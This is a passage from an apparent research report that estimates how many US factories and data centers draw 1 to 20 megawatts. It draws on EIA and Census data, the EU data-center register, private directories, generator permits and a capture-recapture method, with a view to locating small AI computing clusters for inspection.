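Records of individual plants can show which σ is realistic. For *Electricity Unit Value Prices and Purchase Quantities* (2013), Davis, Grim and colleagues built a database from the Census Bureau's annual survey of manufacturers. The database has 1.8 million yearly records for 1963, 1967 and 1972 to 2000, with at least 48,000 plants in each year. They wanted to explain why some factories pay much more for electricity than others, but they also published figures on how much the plants bought.

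The most useful of these are weighted by purchases. If one lines up all factories from the smallest buyer to the largest and adds up their electricity, the figures give the size of the plant at which the running total reaches a given share:

| Share of all factory electricity | Annual purchases of the plant at that point (GWh) | Average load (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.84 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 13.58 | 1.6 |
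| 50% | 85.9 | 9.8 |
| 75% | 452 | 52 |
| 90% | 2,100 | 240 |

Davis and colleagues weight plants by the electricity they purchase. On that weighting, the plant at the 90th percentile bought 739 times as much electricity as the plant at the 10th. If purchases follow a lognormal distribution, that ratio gives σ = 2.6, because weighting by purchases shifts the center of the distribution but does not change σ. When they weight plants by the value of goods shipped instead, the ratio is 381 and σ is 2.3.

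So σ is near 2.5 for manufacturing as a whole. If all 184,124 factories follow a single lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.58 MW, about 12,400 of them draw between 1 and 20 MW. The estimate rises to 18,000 at σ = 2 and falls to 7,800 at σ = 3.

The spread within a single industry should be smaller, because part of the overall spread comes from differences between industries, such as steel mills being larger than print shops. In a lognormal model, the variances within and between industries add up to the total, so subtracting the variance between EIA's industry averages leaves a σ of roughly 1.5 to 1.8 within industries. This is in the upper half of the range tried above and implies about 12,000 to 14,000 factories. *Productivity Dispersion and Input Prices*, a Census Bureau working paper based on the same database, also supports a wide spread, since it found that plants differ greatly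 in output per kilowatt-hour even within narrowly defined industries.

Most of this estimate can also be made without the lognormal curve. Interpolating between the points in the table suggests that plants below 1 MW bought about 20% of factory electricity, plants in the 1–20 MW band about 41%, and larger plants about 39%. Factories bought 807,089 GWh in 2022, so the band's share was about 331,000 GWh. The same interpolation puts the average plant in the band at about 3.5 MW, or 30 GWh a year. Dividing the band's total by that average gives about 11,000 plants.

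The main weakness of this test is that its data are old. In the period that Davis and colleagues studied, plants averaging more than 240 MW used a tenth of factory electricity, and American manufacturing may have fewer plants that large now. If it had none, the other shares would each rise by a ninth, and the count would be about 12,000.

An estimated 10,000 to 15,000 US factories draw one to twenty megawatts, and the best single guess is 12,000. This is an original calculation from EIA and Census Bureau data. Neither agency publishes such a number. The estimate is a little higher than the 8,000 to 12,000 commercial buildings estimated from EIA's other survey, and the evidence is somewhat better because the spread can be checked against plant records.

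Most of these factories are near the bottom of the band. With σ = 2.5 for manufacturing as a whole, the 12,400 would divide roughly as follows:

| Average load | Factories |
|---|---|
| 1–2 MW | 5,600 |
| 2–5 MW | 4,200 |
| 5–10 MW | 1,600 |
| 10–20 MW | 850 |

The numbers for the larger plants depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Still, an inspector looking for a 1 MW AI cluster would face several times as many factories of similar size as an inspector looking for a 10 MW cluster.

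The Census Bureau's confidential files could replace all of this with a direct count, as EIA's microdata could for commercial buildings, but only an approved researcher could use the Census files. Confidentiality might not be much of an obstacle to publishing a national total. Davis and colleagues had to average neighboring percentiles, which blurred their figures slightly, but a single total covering thousands of plants reveals very little about any one of them.

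### Counting by number of employees

Grouping factories by workforce offers a partial check on the industry method. EIA's *Table 11.2 Electricity* (2025) gives net demand for six classes of employment:

| Employees | Net demand (million kWh) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 114,801 | 12% |
| 50–99 | 92,641 | 10% |
| 100–249 | 206,126 | 22% |
| 250–499 | 201,396 | 22% |
| 500–999 | 169,740 | 18% |
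| 1,000 and over | 148,006 | 16% |

The Census Bureau also counts factories by employment size, in a table listed in its *2022 NAICS Sector 31-33- Manufacturing*. Dividing EIA's electricity figure for each size class by the number of factories in that class would give an average load, and applying the lognormal formula to those averages would give a second estimate.

A rougher estimate uses companies in place of factories. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a federal agency, counted 19,891 companies with 50 to 99 employees that did some manufacturing in 2021, and 14,066 with 100 to 249 (*Companies with manufacturing activities in the United States, by company size*). If each company had exactly one factory, the average load would be 0.53 MW in the smaller class and 1.67 MW in the larger, so the average factory would pass 1 MW at around 100 employees. With σ = 1.5,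 about 2,400 factories in the smaller class and 4,700 in the larger would draw 1 to 20 MW.

That makes 7,100 plants before adding those with fewer than 50 or more than 249 workers, which is consistent with a total of 10,000 to 15,000. This is weak evidence for that total, because a company with 200 employees may run three small plants, and many factories with 200 workers belong to much bigger companies.

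The Census Bureau's *New Economic Census Establishment and Firm Size Statistics Available* (2025) reports that health care had 4,360 establishments with at least 500 employees, more than any other sector. The release covers "most sectors", and if manufacturing is one of them, there are fewer than 4,360 factories of that size. Those factories used 317,746 million kWh in a year, so they would average at least 8.3 MW each. Many probably draw between one and twenty megawatts, and some must draw well over twenty.

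Factories with fewer than 50 workers together used enough electricity for at most 13,100 sites drawing 1 MW each. The real number must be much lower, because most of the country's factories are small and this total is divided among all of them.

Headcount is only a rough guide to a factory's load. In EIA's *Table 6.4 Consumption ratios of fuel, 2022* (2026), energy use per employee rises from 907 million British thermal units in the smallest size class to 2,432 million in factories with 500 to 999 workers, then falls to 1,446 million in the largest class. It may fall because the largest class includes many assembly plants, which need many workers but less energy.

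### Sampling errors and withheld figures

Sampling error matters much less here than the assumed spread. EIA's relative standard error is 1.6% for the number of establishments using electricity and 2.6% for their net demand. The error can be far larger for a single industry. The count of 210 car plants has an error of 31.1%, which gives a 95% range of about 80 to 340. EIA knows their electricity use to within 1.2%, so nearly all the uncertainty is about how many small plants share it. Their average load could be anywhere from 2.7 to 11.3 MW. The count of 286 aircraft factories has an error of 42.6%.

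Plastics and rubber plants matter more to the total. Their count is fairly precise, but the estimate of their electricity use has an error of 18.4%. Raising or lowering that estimate by 18.4% changes the industry's contribution by about 300 factories, much less than the difference between the counts for σ = 1.5 and σ = 2.

EIA withholds a figure if its relative standard error is above 50%, or if publishing it would reveal data about an individual establishment. Furniture is the only branch missing from the national figures for net demand, because its error is 50.5%. Subtracting all the other branches from the total leaves about 9,300 million kWh, or an average of 0.13 MW per furniture factory, so the gap hardly affects the count. Withheld figures affect regional estimates more. For example, EIA withholds the net demand of pulp mills in three of the four regions.

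EIA's *Number of establishments by quantity of purchased electricity, natural gas, and steam* (2025) also splits factories by supplier. Of the 184,031 factories that bought electricity, 60,931 bought none from their local utility, so a count based only on a utility's own sales could miss a third of the factories.

### What the survey leaves out

Two or more establishments can share a grid connection. For example, a gas producer with a plant on a steel mill's grounds would be a separate establishment, but it might take its power through the mill's connection. Such sharing would make the count of establishments somewhat higher than the count of sites, but the survey doesn't show how often it happens.

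The larger gap is that MECS covers only factories, which leaves out other industrial sites such as mines, oil and gas fields and farms. Davis and colleagues note that EIA's general statistics on industrial electricity combine manufacturing with mining, construction and agriculture, and that manufacturing uses by far the most. There are therefore probably fewer missing sites than factories, but a deep mine or a large oil field can easily average more than 1 MW. Utilities' industrial billing classes may include the missing sites.

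Waterworks are missing too, because they don't manufacture anything, so a city pumping station that averages 3 MW appears in neither of EIA's surveys.

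## Compulsory reporting and official registers of data centers

Neither of EIA's surveys covers standalone data centers properly, and when the agency asked 50 of them to provide data voluntarily in 2018, only nine responded. European governments have instead tried requiring data centers to report by law. A legal requirement raises the response rate, and it also forces lawmakers to define a data center and set a size above which every one must report. With full compliance, an analyst could count the facilities on the resulting list without weights or sampling error. So far, many European data centers have not reported, so the count depends on which ones are missing.

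### The European Union's database

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which sets out the details, require operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing power to report every year. They must give each site's name, owner, location, type, installed computing power, floor area, and electricity use over the last calendar year, along with figures on water, waste heat and data traffic. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The first reports, covering 2023, were due in September 2024.

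The reports include annual electricity use, so an official with access to the database would need only a few minutes to count the sites that draw one to twenty megawatts. But the published size classes are based on installed computing power, so outsiders have to convert them to electricity draw.

Two ratios of metered draw to installed computing power can be calculated from the reports. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, gives a median of 1,287 kW of installed computing power and a median electricity use of 7.98 GWh a year, or an average of 0.91 MW. That is 0.71 MW at the meter for each megawatt installed, though this is rough because the two medians may belong to different sites. The German averages are 2.93 MW installed and 1.61 MW at the meter, a ratio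 of 0.55.

Both ratios seem low, given that the load at the meter includes cooling. The computing equipment alone averaged 48% of its installed power by the EU medians and 41% by the German averages. Guidi and colleagues assumed 48% to 70% for American hyperscale sites. Ordinary European data centers seem to use a smaller share of their installed power, so applying the hyperscale figure to them would put too many in the one-to-twenty-megawatt band.

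The EU-wide averages are not useful for this purpose. They imply that a typical site has 17.1 MW of installed computing power but draws only 2.3 MW, a gap that is implausible across a whole industry. The Commission's assessment attributes similar oddities in the same table to outliers or to operators misreading the units.

### Where the thresholds fall

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 sets a threshold of 300 kW, lower than the EU's. The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would cover data centers with at least 1 MW of computing load if they serve outside customers, and at least 10 MW if a company runs them only for itself. The bill is meant to protect services from attack and failure, so even a complete British register might not record electricity use.

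The table converts each threshold at the two rates above.

| Rule | Installed power | Average load at the meter | Part of the 1–20 MW band covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 300 kW | 0.16–0.21 MW | all |
| EU | 500 kW | 0.27–0.35 MW | all |
| UK bill, sites serving customers | 1 MW | 0.55–0.71 MW | nearly all |
| UK bill, companies' own sites | 10 MW | 5.5–7.1 MW | the upper part |

The EU threshold covers almost every site in the band. A site with less than 500 kW of computing equipment would need a PUE above 2 to draw 1 MW, even at full load. The British threshold of 1 MW would miss a few small, busy sites. The 10 MW threshold would miss far more, because a bank or university whose own data center averages 3 MW would not have to register it.

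### How many sites reported

By June 2025, 770 data centers had submitted reports for the first year. The Commission's assessment estimates that the EU had 2,199, so 35% reported.

Response rates vary widely between countries. Six countries contributed no usable data: Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Estonia sent figures for three sites, but as ranges. Germany had 335 reports from an estimated 456 sites, or 73%, while France had 133 from 264, Italy 23 from 178 and Ireland 18 from 123. Without Germany, the EU's response rate falls to 25%, not much higher than EIA got with voluntary requests.

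The 35% is uncertain because nobody knows how many data centers should have reported. The Commission's consultants found that no national government could supply a full count. They based their estimate mostly on Data Center Map, a directory in which listing is voluntary, and adjusted it with help from trade associations. For Germany, they also cite another directory with 529 sites, which would lower the country's response rate from 73% to 63%. *Data centres* (Fabbri, 2026) reports almost 2,800 data centers in the EU. The 770 that reported are 28% of that total, though some of those sites will have opened since.

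The response rate among sites required to report could be higher than 35%, because directories include sites below 500 kW, which mostly have no duty to report. It could also be lower, because directories often miss the data centers that companies run for themselves. EUDCA, the industry's European association, has identified almost 9,000 of these with at least 50 kW, most of them small. If even a tenth have more than 500 kW, that is about 900 sites, many of them probably absent from the 2,199.

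The register is better than other sources for these in-house data centers. Enterprise sites account for 29% of the reports, or more than 200 sites, each declared by its owner.

Many operators did not report, partly because the system was new. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting it, and operators with many sites had trouble uploading their data in bulk. The consultants also point to colocation sites, whose owners often can't see what their customers' machines are doing. That is a good reason for leaving out figures on servers and data traffic, but a weak one for not reporting at all, since the owner can read the building's electricity meter. Of the reports submitted, 97% had a usable figure for total electricity use, even though operators could leave it out in the first year if they gave a reason.

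A second year of reporting doesn't seem to have resolved the problems with the data. According to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), worries about confidentiality compromised the 2025 round, which covered 2024. The Netherlands published its data first and most openly, which exposed continuing quality problems.

This supports Scher and Thiergart's worry that declaring data centers would burden governments. In the first year, European governments failed to produce reports for about two-thirds of their estimated sites, even though they had far less at stake than they would under an AI agreement.

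### The share between 1 and 20 MW

The Commission's assessment sorts the reporting sites into five size classes. The last column is the EU total minus Germany.

| Installed computing power | EU | Germany | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–500 kW | 101 | 57 | 44 |
| 500 kW–1 MW | 140 | 64 | 76 |
| 1–2 MW | 185 | 103 | 82 |
| 2–10 MW | 217 | 75 | 142 |
| Over 10 MW | 55 | 22 | 33 |
| Not in any class | 72 | 14 | 58 |
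| All reporting sites | 770 | 335 | 435 |

The classes above 500 kW add up to 597 sites, but another table in the same assessment lists 608. Seventy-two sites have no class, and 31 of those are in the Netherlands.

Of the 698 sites classified by installed computing power, 402 (58%) have between 1 and 10 MW. Some of the 55 largest must have between 10 and 20 MW, and including all of them would raise the share to 65%. So about three in five registered data centers have 1 to 20 MW of computing power installed. The share also depends on the minimum size the register covers. Leaving out sites below 500 kW raises it to between 67% and 77%.

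The share is smaller when measured by average load. The median site draws 0.91 MW, so more than half of the reporting sites are below the bottom of the band. At the two conversion rates, a site needs between 1.4 and 1.8 MW of installed computing power to average 1 MW at the meter. All 272 sites above 2 MW should qualify, unless they use unusually little of their capacity. If the 185 sites in the 1–2 MW class are spread evenly across it, between 33 and 109 of them also qualify.

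That makes 305 to 381 sites, but the median implies a maximum of about 350. Sites that average more than 20 MW must then be subtracted. There are 15 to 20 of these if the number of sites keeps falling with size above 10 MW as it does between 2 and 10 MW. This leaves roughly 285 to 330 sites in the band, or 41% to 47% of those with a known size.

Applying that share to the estimated 2,199 data centers gives about 900 to 1,000 in the EU with an average load of 1 to 20 MW, and applying it to Fabbri's 2,800 gives up to 1,300. This assumes that the missing sites resemble the ones that reported. They may well be larger, because Germany supplied 44% of the reports but has only about 21% of the estimated sites, and its data centers are small. Of those with a known size, 30% have more than 2 MW installed, compared with 46% elsewhere. On the other hand, the directories' totals include many sites too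 small to have to report. About 1,000 is a reasonable working figure, but the count of 285 or so that have reported is more reliable.

### Why the European share may not travel

Countries differ most in the register's top size class, which starts at 10 MW and has no upper limit. It includes only 7% of the German sites with a known size and none of Poland's 32. In Ireland, where American cloud companies have built many of their European data centers, it includes 4 of 18. Ireland's sites are too few to be reliable evidence, but they suggest that a country with more hyperscale sites would have a larger share in this class.

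A larger share of data centers is probably above 20 MW in the United States than in Europe. In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 24% of facilities had at least 30 MW of computing capacity, while only 8% of those in the European register had more than 10 MW. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the European data cover 2023 and operators who answer Uptime's surveys may run bigger sites than average. The share between 1 and 20 MW isn't necessarily smaller in the United States, because if sites there are generally bigger, fewer would also be below 1 MW.

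The error is easier to guess for China, where applying the European 41% to 47% would probably overstate the band. *AI Weekly* (2026), a set of slides from the Japanese bank MUFG, shows the United States with the most data centers and China with fewer but much larger ones. This guess assumes that the pattern holds for the whole industry and not only for the sites that commercial databases track.

Local conditions also shape Europe's distribution of data center sizes. MUFG describes long queues for grid connections and a shortage of land in the cities where European data centers cluster, and both would tend to keep sites small. New construction is moving to the Nordic countries and southern Europe, where there is more room, so the European share may change even in Europe.

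### What outsiders can see

The European Commission must publish the reported data only in aggregated form, which it does through an online dashboard. The aggregated data are enough for a rough count like the one above, but not for checking that count against a directory site by site.

Reporters for Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) filed freedom-of-information requests in all 27 member states for the full set of indicators and asked the Commission for a sample of its data. Lighthouse Reports has also filed a complaint, described in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), which argues that the Commission is breaking an international treaty on access to environmental information by withholding figures for individual sites.

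A proposed rating scheme would make the register slightly more public. The Commission proposed it on September 21, 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it. The scheme keeps the 500 kW threshold. The law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) explains that, under the July draft, each data center would get a public label grading its energy and water use from A to G, with the first labels due by August 15, 2027. Smaller sites could join voluntarily, and defense sites would remain exempt.

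Public labels would let anyone count the data centers above 500 kW that comply and compare them with a directory. The labels wouldn't show which ones draw 1 to 20 MW, because the main energy grade is based on PUE, a ratio, and a site drawing 1 MW can have the same PUE as one drawing 100 MW. Lighthouse Reports similarly complains that the labels replace the real figures with ratios.

### The American pilots and the promised survey

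The United States has no national register of data centers, but the Energy Information Administration launched three trial surveys in March 2026 (EIA, 2026). It used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies with data centers in those places and asked each to report on at least one site there. The questions cover energy sources, electricity use, the building, its servers and its cooling.

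In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA defines a data-center facility broadly, as "dedicated buildings or delineated portions primarily housing computer servers" and related equipment, including the power, cooling and network systems that support them. The phrase "delineated portions" includes server rooms inside hospitals and offices, and the definition sets no minimum size. This breadth makes the count more complete, but it could lead to double counting if the results are merged with a count of buildings.

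A Council of the EU document from June 2026 defines a data center as "a structure or a group of structures", so a campus of four halls can be a single entry, but EIA's definition does not specify whether the four halls are one facility or four.

The pilots can't produce a national count. A company with a dozen data centers may report on just one, and if it picks the newest or the best metered, its answer will not represent the other eleven. If all 196 companies reported on one site each, EIA would have data on 196 sites, compared with about 3,000 in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's national dataset. At the 2018 response rate, it would have data on about 35. The list of companies may be more useful than their answers, because EIA lacked a proper sampling frame last time.

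EIA planned a second round with a revised questionnaire in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by September 30, 2026. The results will not be official statistics, though the agency can use them in research reports. After evaluating the results, EIA plans to develop a compulsory national survey.

EIA said that "we currently plan to develop a mandatory survey(s)", which is less definite than the press release *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) suggests. The day after that release, TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) noted that the agency had not published a national timeline or a means of enforcement.

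The Paperwork Reduction Act requires EIA to publish a notice and invite comments before it can make anyone answer a survey. EIA published such a notice in the Federal Register in the spring for a new annual survey of factories (EIA, 2026). No notice for data centers seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the compulsory survey is still a plan, and first results are unlikely before 2028.

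*Information is Power* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for Congress to pass a law directing EIA to collect each facility's electricity use, split between computing, cooling and power equipment, and to separate the training of AI models from their everyday use. If operators answered honestly, that last item would show which data centers run AI.

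State rules don't fill the gap for facilities that draw 1 to 20 MW. The best-known, Texas's Senate Bill 6 of 2025, requires large new customers to disclose information about their plans and backup generators when they ask for a grid connection, but it is aimed at loads of 75 MW or more.

In *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (2026), Warren's office describes a request for annual reports from data centers "and other large energy consumers". This is the most useful proposal for counting the whole band, but it has received the least attention. Depending on the threshold, it could also include hospitals, factories, waterworks and cryptocurrency mines, each reporting its own annual use. EIA replied by offering a survey of data centers.

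## Data-center directories, permits and satellite images

The United States has no official register of data centers, so people usually take a national total from a private directory or a tracker compiled from public records. Totals published in 2026 ranged from under 1,000 to more than 6,000, and different definitions account for much of that spread. A harder problem is that many directories work best for data centers whose operators seek customers, which many operators of one-to-twenty-megawatt sites don't do.

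### How a data center gets onto a list

Data Center Map's *About our Data* reports 13,525 listings from 3,515 operators worldwide. Operators can edit their own entries, and the rest come from outside databases, the company's searches and tips from users. The company offers the directory to operators as a marketing tool, and some pay for a premium listing. It also helps buyers get quotes.

Companies that rent out data-center space have good reason to be listed in a directory, but a bank that runs a data center for its own use does not, and may prefer to keep the address secret. Data Center Map acknowledges that its coverage of enterprise and government sites is limited, and it includes only some cryptocurrency mines and hyperscale operators. Its minimum size is ten cabinets, which should exclude almost no facilities that draw one to twenty megawatts.

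PeeringDB is a free database that network operators use to find places where they can connect to each other. PeeringDB (2020) defines a facility as a public, centralized location that houses tenants' equipment, which is close to a definition of colocation. According to PeeringDB's *Our Culture*, data centers maintain their own records. They benefit from doing so because networks use the database to find them.

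PeeringDB listed 1,380 US data centers in July 2026, only 34 of which had joined in the previous twelve months, according to Mitchell's *Measuring Data Center Growth*. By contrast, Business Insider's *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026) found that states issued permits for 176 new data centers in 2025. Many of the new sites are huge complexes for a single company, so they don't need a listing to attract tenants.

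Other lists start from public records. Cleanview, an energy data company, looks for air permits, building permits, rezonings and utility filings. Its article *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* adds investor presentations and local news, and says that the first version of the list took three people most of a summer. This method can find owners who would rather stay hidden, but researchers put their effort into the sites that interest the public. *Data centers in the United States* says that Cleanview focuses more on hyperscale and AI sites.

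The best freely downloadable source is Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *IM3 Open Source Data Center Atlas*. It uses OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, and gives floor areas but no power figures. The atlas gives no total, and adding up its separate layers for points, buildings and campuses would double-count the sites that appear in two of them. *Map & projects*, an anonymous website, lists 1,544 facilities from OpenStreetMap, apparently all in the United States, but it is a weak source.

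### The US totals side by side

In *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, a Pew Research Center analysis, Seets and Radde (2026) counted more than 3,000 operating data centers using Data Center Map's listings. Their regional figures add up to 3,068. Baxtel, a commercial directory, counts 6,099 facilities on its *United States Data Center Market* page. More Than Just Parks' *America's Data Centers, Mapped and Sourced* includes only facilities that it can trace to a public source.

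| Source | Date | Unit | Operating | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxtel | November 2026 | Facilities | 6,099, apparently including some not yet running | |
| Seets and Radde | February 2026 | Facilities, which can be rooms | 3,068 | 1,556 |
| Cleanview | December 2026 | Buildings | 1,571 | 3,668 |
| Mitchell | July 2026 | Places that house tenants' equipment | 1,380 | |
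| More Than Just Parks | October 2026 | Facilities with a public source | 909 | 1,273 |
| Cleanview | December 2026 | Campuses | 662 | 1,103 |

Baxtel's national total is the largest, probably because it includes sites under construction as well as operating ones. It may also include projects at an earlier stage. Baxtel's count of 411 Amazon sites combines 263 in operation with 148 under construction, and it counts Google, Meta and Microsoft sites the same way.

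Pew's count of 3,068 data centers is higher than Cleanview's 1,571 largely because directories can list rooms in the same building separately. Data Center Map, for example, defines a facility as an entire building or one or more rooms inside it. Cleanview points out that ten "data centers" in such a directory could be ten rooms in one building, which Cleanview would count as one. Cleanview also leaves out many small colocation and enterprise sites that the directories include, so some of the gap is real data centers missing from its count.

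The campus is usually the best unit for a count based on load at the grid connection. Cleanview's count of 662 operating campuses is too low, because Cleanview seems to put any campus with a building under construction in a separate group of 305. For example, Amazon's New Carlisle campus is on the list of the largest sites under construction, although it already has 1,032 MW of operating capacity. The number of Cleanview's campuses with at least one running building must therefore be between 662 and 967.

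Leasing also complicates the count. If a cloud company leases a whole building from a colocation company, the building could appear under either company's name, or both. PeeringDB lets operators decide how to group their buildings, and its *HOWTO* allows them to register facilities up to 50 kilometers apart as one campus. This grouping is fine for planning a network but useless for finding a grid connection.

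Counts can differ widely even for one company. Baxtel lists 92 operating Meta sites, Business Insider found permits for 38, and Meta told Business Insider that it had 28. Presumably Baxtel counts buildings while Meta counts campuses. Meta said some of the permits were for offices with a few servers.

The gap between sources varies by state, so no single factor converts one source's count into another's. Axios' *America's data center growth hot spots, mapped* (2025) took its figures from a report by two industry groups, which listed 663 operating data centers in Virginia, 405 in Texas and 162 in Georgia. Two months later, Seets and Radde reported 398, 296 and 94. The industry figure is 67% higher in Virginia, 37% in Texas and 72% in Georgia.

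A change in one source over time can also mislead. Construction Dive reported that the number of operating projects on Cleanview's list rose by 124% between March 16 and August 24, 2026. But according to Cleanview's own history, the number of operating buildings took about a decade to grow from 500 to 1,427, so most of the 124% increase must have come from better coverage or a new way of counting.

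Worldwide directories have the same weaknesses. S&P Global's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base* covers more than 13,000 facilities, close to Data Center Map's 13,525 listings. DC Byte's *The World's Most Comprehensive Data Center Map* covers more than 8,300. The S&P Global and DC Byte directories both include sites under construction, and DC Byte also includes land where construction hasn't started.

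### Which entries have a power figure

Only 5,010 of Data Center Map's 13,525 listings (37%) give power in megawatts, and 962 give a PUE. The listings that give power are unlikely to be a random sample, because an operator with a big new site has a reason to publicize its capacity, while the owner of a few rooms in an old telephone building may never have published a figure.

The numbers are generally capacities, and Cleanview sells both the whole-facility and the computing figure for each building. Some published capacities are optimistic. *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases*, Synergy Research Group's tally of the world's hyperscale sites at the end of 2024, discounted marketing claims that described future plans more than installed equipment.

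None of these directories publishes the share of its entries that average between 1 and 20 MW. A subscriber could approximate it by selecting sites with about 1.7 to 34 MW of capacity at the meter, which corresponds to that range if sites use 58% of their capacity, the figure from Guidi and colleagues. The data available without a subscription mostly cover large sites. Baxtel publishes free capacity figures for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose 563 operating sites average 45 MW. In June 2026 Cleanview listed 751 operating data centers with a combined capacity of 31,255 MW, or about 42 MW each. At 58% use, the average site in either group would draw more than 20 MW.

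Even with more access to data, Guidi and colleagues had to estimate the capacity of each hyperscale site in their study from its floor area. They merged several sources and preferred Baxtel's data when the sources disagreed. Some addresses were out of date or belonged to another building on the campus, so they checked locations against aerial images.

### What backup generators reveal

Nearly every data center has diesel generators for power cuts, and state regulators generally require an air permit for them. Permits can therefore reveal facilities that directories miss because their owners don't advertise. They also describe the generators, whose size depends on the facility's load.

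Business Insider asked all 50 states and Washington, DC, for these permits. Its updated map, *See if there's a data center near you with our new interactive* (2026), shows 1,416 data centers built or approved by the end of 2025. *American Data Centers* (2025), a technical blog post, extracted the records behind the previous year's map and found 1,240. Adding the 176 new sites from 2025 gives exactly 1,416, which suggests that no sites were removed from the list. The oldest permit dates from 1976, so a few of these data centers may have closed.

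Estimating a site's load from its generators requires guessing how much of the generating capacity is spare. In the extracted record for an Apple site in Mesa, Arizona, the generators total 186 MW. Business Insider's method puts the load at 25% of that total, or 47 MW, if the site has a full duplicate set of generators, and at 40%, or 74 MW, if it has only a small reserve beyond what it needs.

At those rates, a site that averages 1 MW has 2.5 to 4 MW of generators, and one that averages 20 MW has 50 to 80 MW. A site with 60 MW of generators could therefore average more or less than 20 MW. The permit for a 1 MW site would list one or two large engines.

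Data entry is another source of error. The notes on the Apple record list 69 engines totaling about 357,000 horsepower, but the estimate is based on 249,715. Some engines may have been replacements or never installed. If the larger total is correct, every estimate for the site would rise by 43%.

The method works surprisingly well for the country as a whole. Business Insider estimates that all the data centers permitted through 2025 would use 224.3 to 358.8 TWh a year, 50% more than the year before, which implies an earlier estimate of about 150 to 239 TWh. The midpoint of that range is 194 TWh, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's researchers put actual use in 2024 at 192 TWh. The close match must be partly luck, because the estimate has errors in both directions. It is too high for sites that were unfinished or partly empty. The operator QTS, for example, told Business Insider that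 its current use was below the estimate because the permits anticipate growth. But the permits also miss some sites altogether, which lowers the total.

The 1,240 records also give a rough idea of how many sites are in the band. They include 156 possible hyperscale sites and 880 that are not hyperscale. The other 204 had redacted permits, multiple permits or no size. Business Insider's 2026 analysis puts the hyperscale threshold at 40 MW. If the earlier analysis used the same threshold, about 15% of the sites with a known size are above 40 MW.

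A lognormal curve, the same kind used above for factories, converts that 15% into an estimate of the share of sites that average 1 to 20 MW. The share is about 63% or 64% with a log-spread σ of 1 or 1.5, and 55% with σ = 2. The curve doesn't fit exactly, because it implies an average of at least 23 MW per site, while Business Insider's totals for that year imply 14 to 22 MW. The estimate is therefore only precise enough to put the share at roughly half to two-thirds. This is higher than the 41% to 47% in the European register, as one would expect if the smallest data centers are less likely to have a permit on file.

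Counting the records directly is a better method. Each record with usable generator data has a low and a high estimate of its load, and the file was part of a public web page. A few lines of code would count the records between 1 and 20 MW under each estimate.

### What the permits miss

Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, told Business Insider that it had 79 US data centers built or under construction at the end of 2025. Business Insider had found permits for 56, or 71%, which is a rare check on how many data centers a permit search finds. Some of the other 23 may be in buildings where the landlord owns the generators and holds the permit.

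Sizes are also missing from some permits. For 17 of Google's 53 data centers, Business Insider received permits with some or all of the text blacked out as a trade secret. Sites with their own power plants are missing or look far too small, because some developers skip the diesel generators. This has little effect on a count of 1 to 20 MW facilities, since a company that builds its own power plant usually needs far more than 20 MW.

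The states also differ in what they require and publish. Texas has approved at least 38 data centers since 2024 under minor permits, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, so a search of the state's major permits would miss them. Virginia publishes a list of 188 generator permits for data centers, less than half the number of operating data centers that Pew gives for the state. But one permit can cover several data centers, and *American Data Centers* quotes one that covers six of Amazon's.

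Permits also don't record how much electricity a site uses. OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) notes that data centers in Oregon need to run their generators for only about 12 hours a year for maintenance, and that the permits set pollution limits for those hours. Researchers therefore have to infer a site's load from generators that are almost always off.

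### Estimating the sites missing from both lists

Two incomplete lists can provide an estimate of how many sites are on neither. Biologists count fish this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose that a directory has 400 data centers, a permit list has 300, and 150 are on both. The directory then has half of the sites on the permit list. If it has half of all the others too, the total must be 800:

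total = 400 × 300 ÷ 150 = 800

Together the lists name 550 different sites, so an estimated 250 are missing from both. The margin of error from chance is fairly small, about 70 sites either way.

The assumption that the lists are independent is much more worrying. A big site with its name on the building is easier to find in both directories and permits. In the invented example below, the true total is 1,200 data centers, and both lists include a far larger share of the 200 prominent ones than of the rest.

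| Kind of site | True number | On the directory | On the permit list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 200 | 160 | 140 | 112 |
| Obscure | 1,000 | 240 | 160 | 38 |
| All | 1,200 | 400 | 300 | 150 |

The lists are independent within each row, but the bottom row has the same three counts as before, so it gives the same estimate of 800, which is 400 too low. Splitting the sites by size or type before calculating would fix this, but it requires knowing each site's size or type.

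Missed matches cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Data centers often have one name in a directory and another on a permit. Apple's site in Mesa, for example, belongs on paper to Platypus Development LLC. If an analyst failed to recognize 30 of the 150 matches, the overlap would fall to 120 and the estimate would rise to 1,000. Comparing a list of buildings with a list of campuses would also cause many missed matches.

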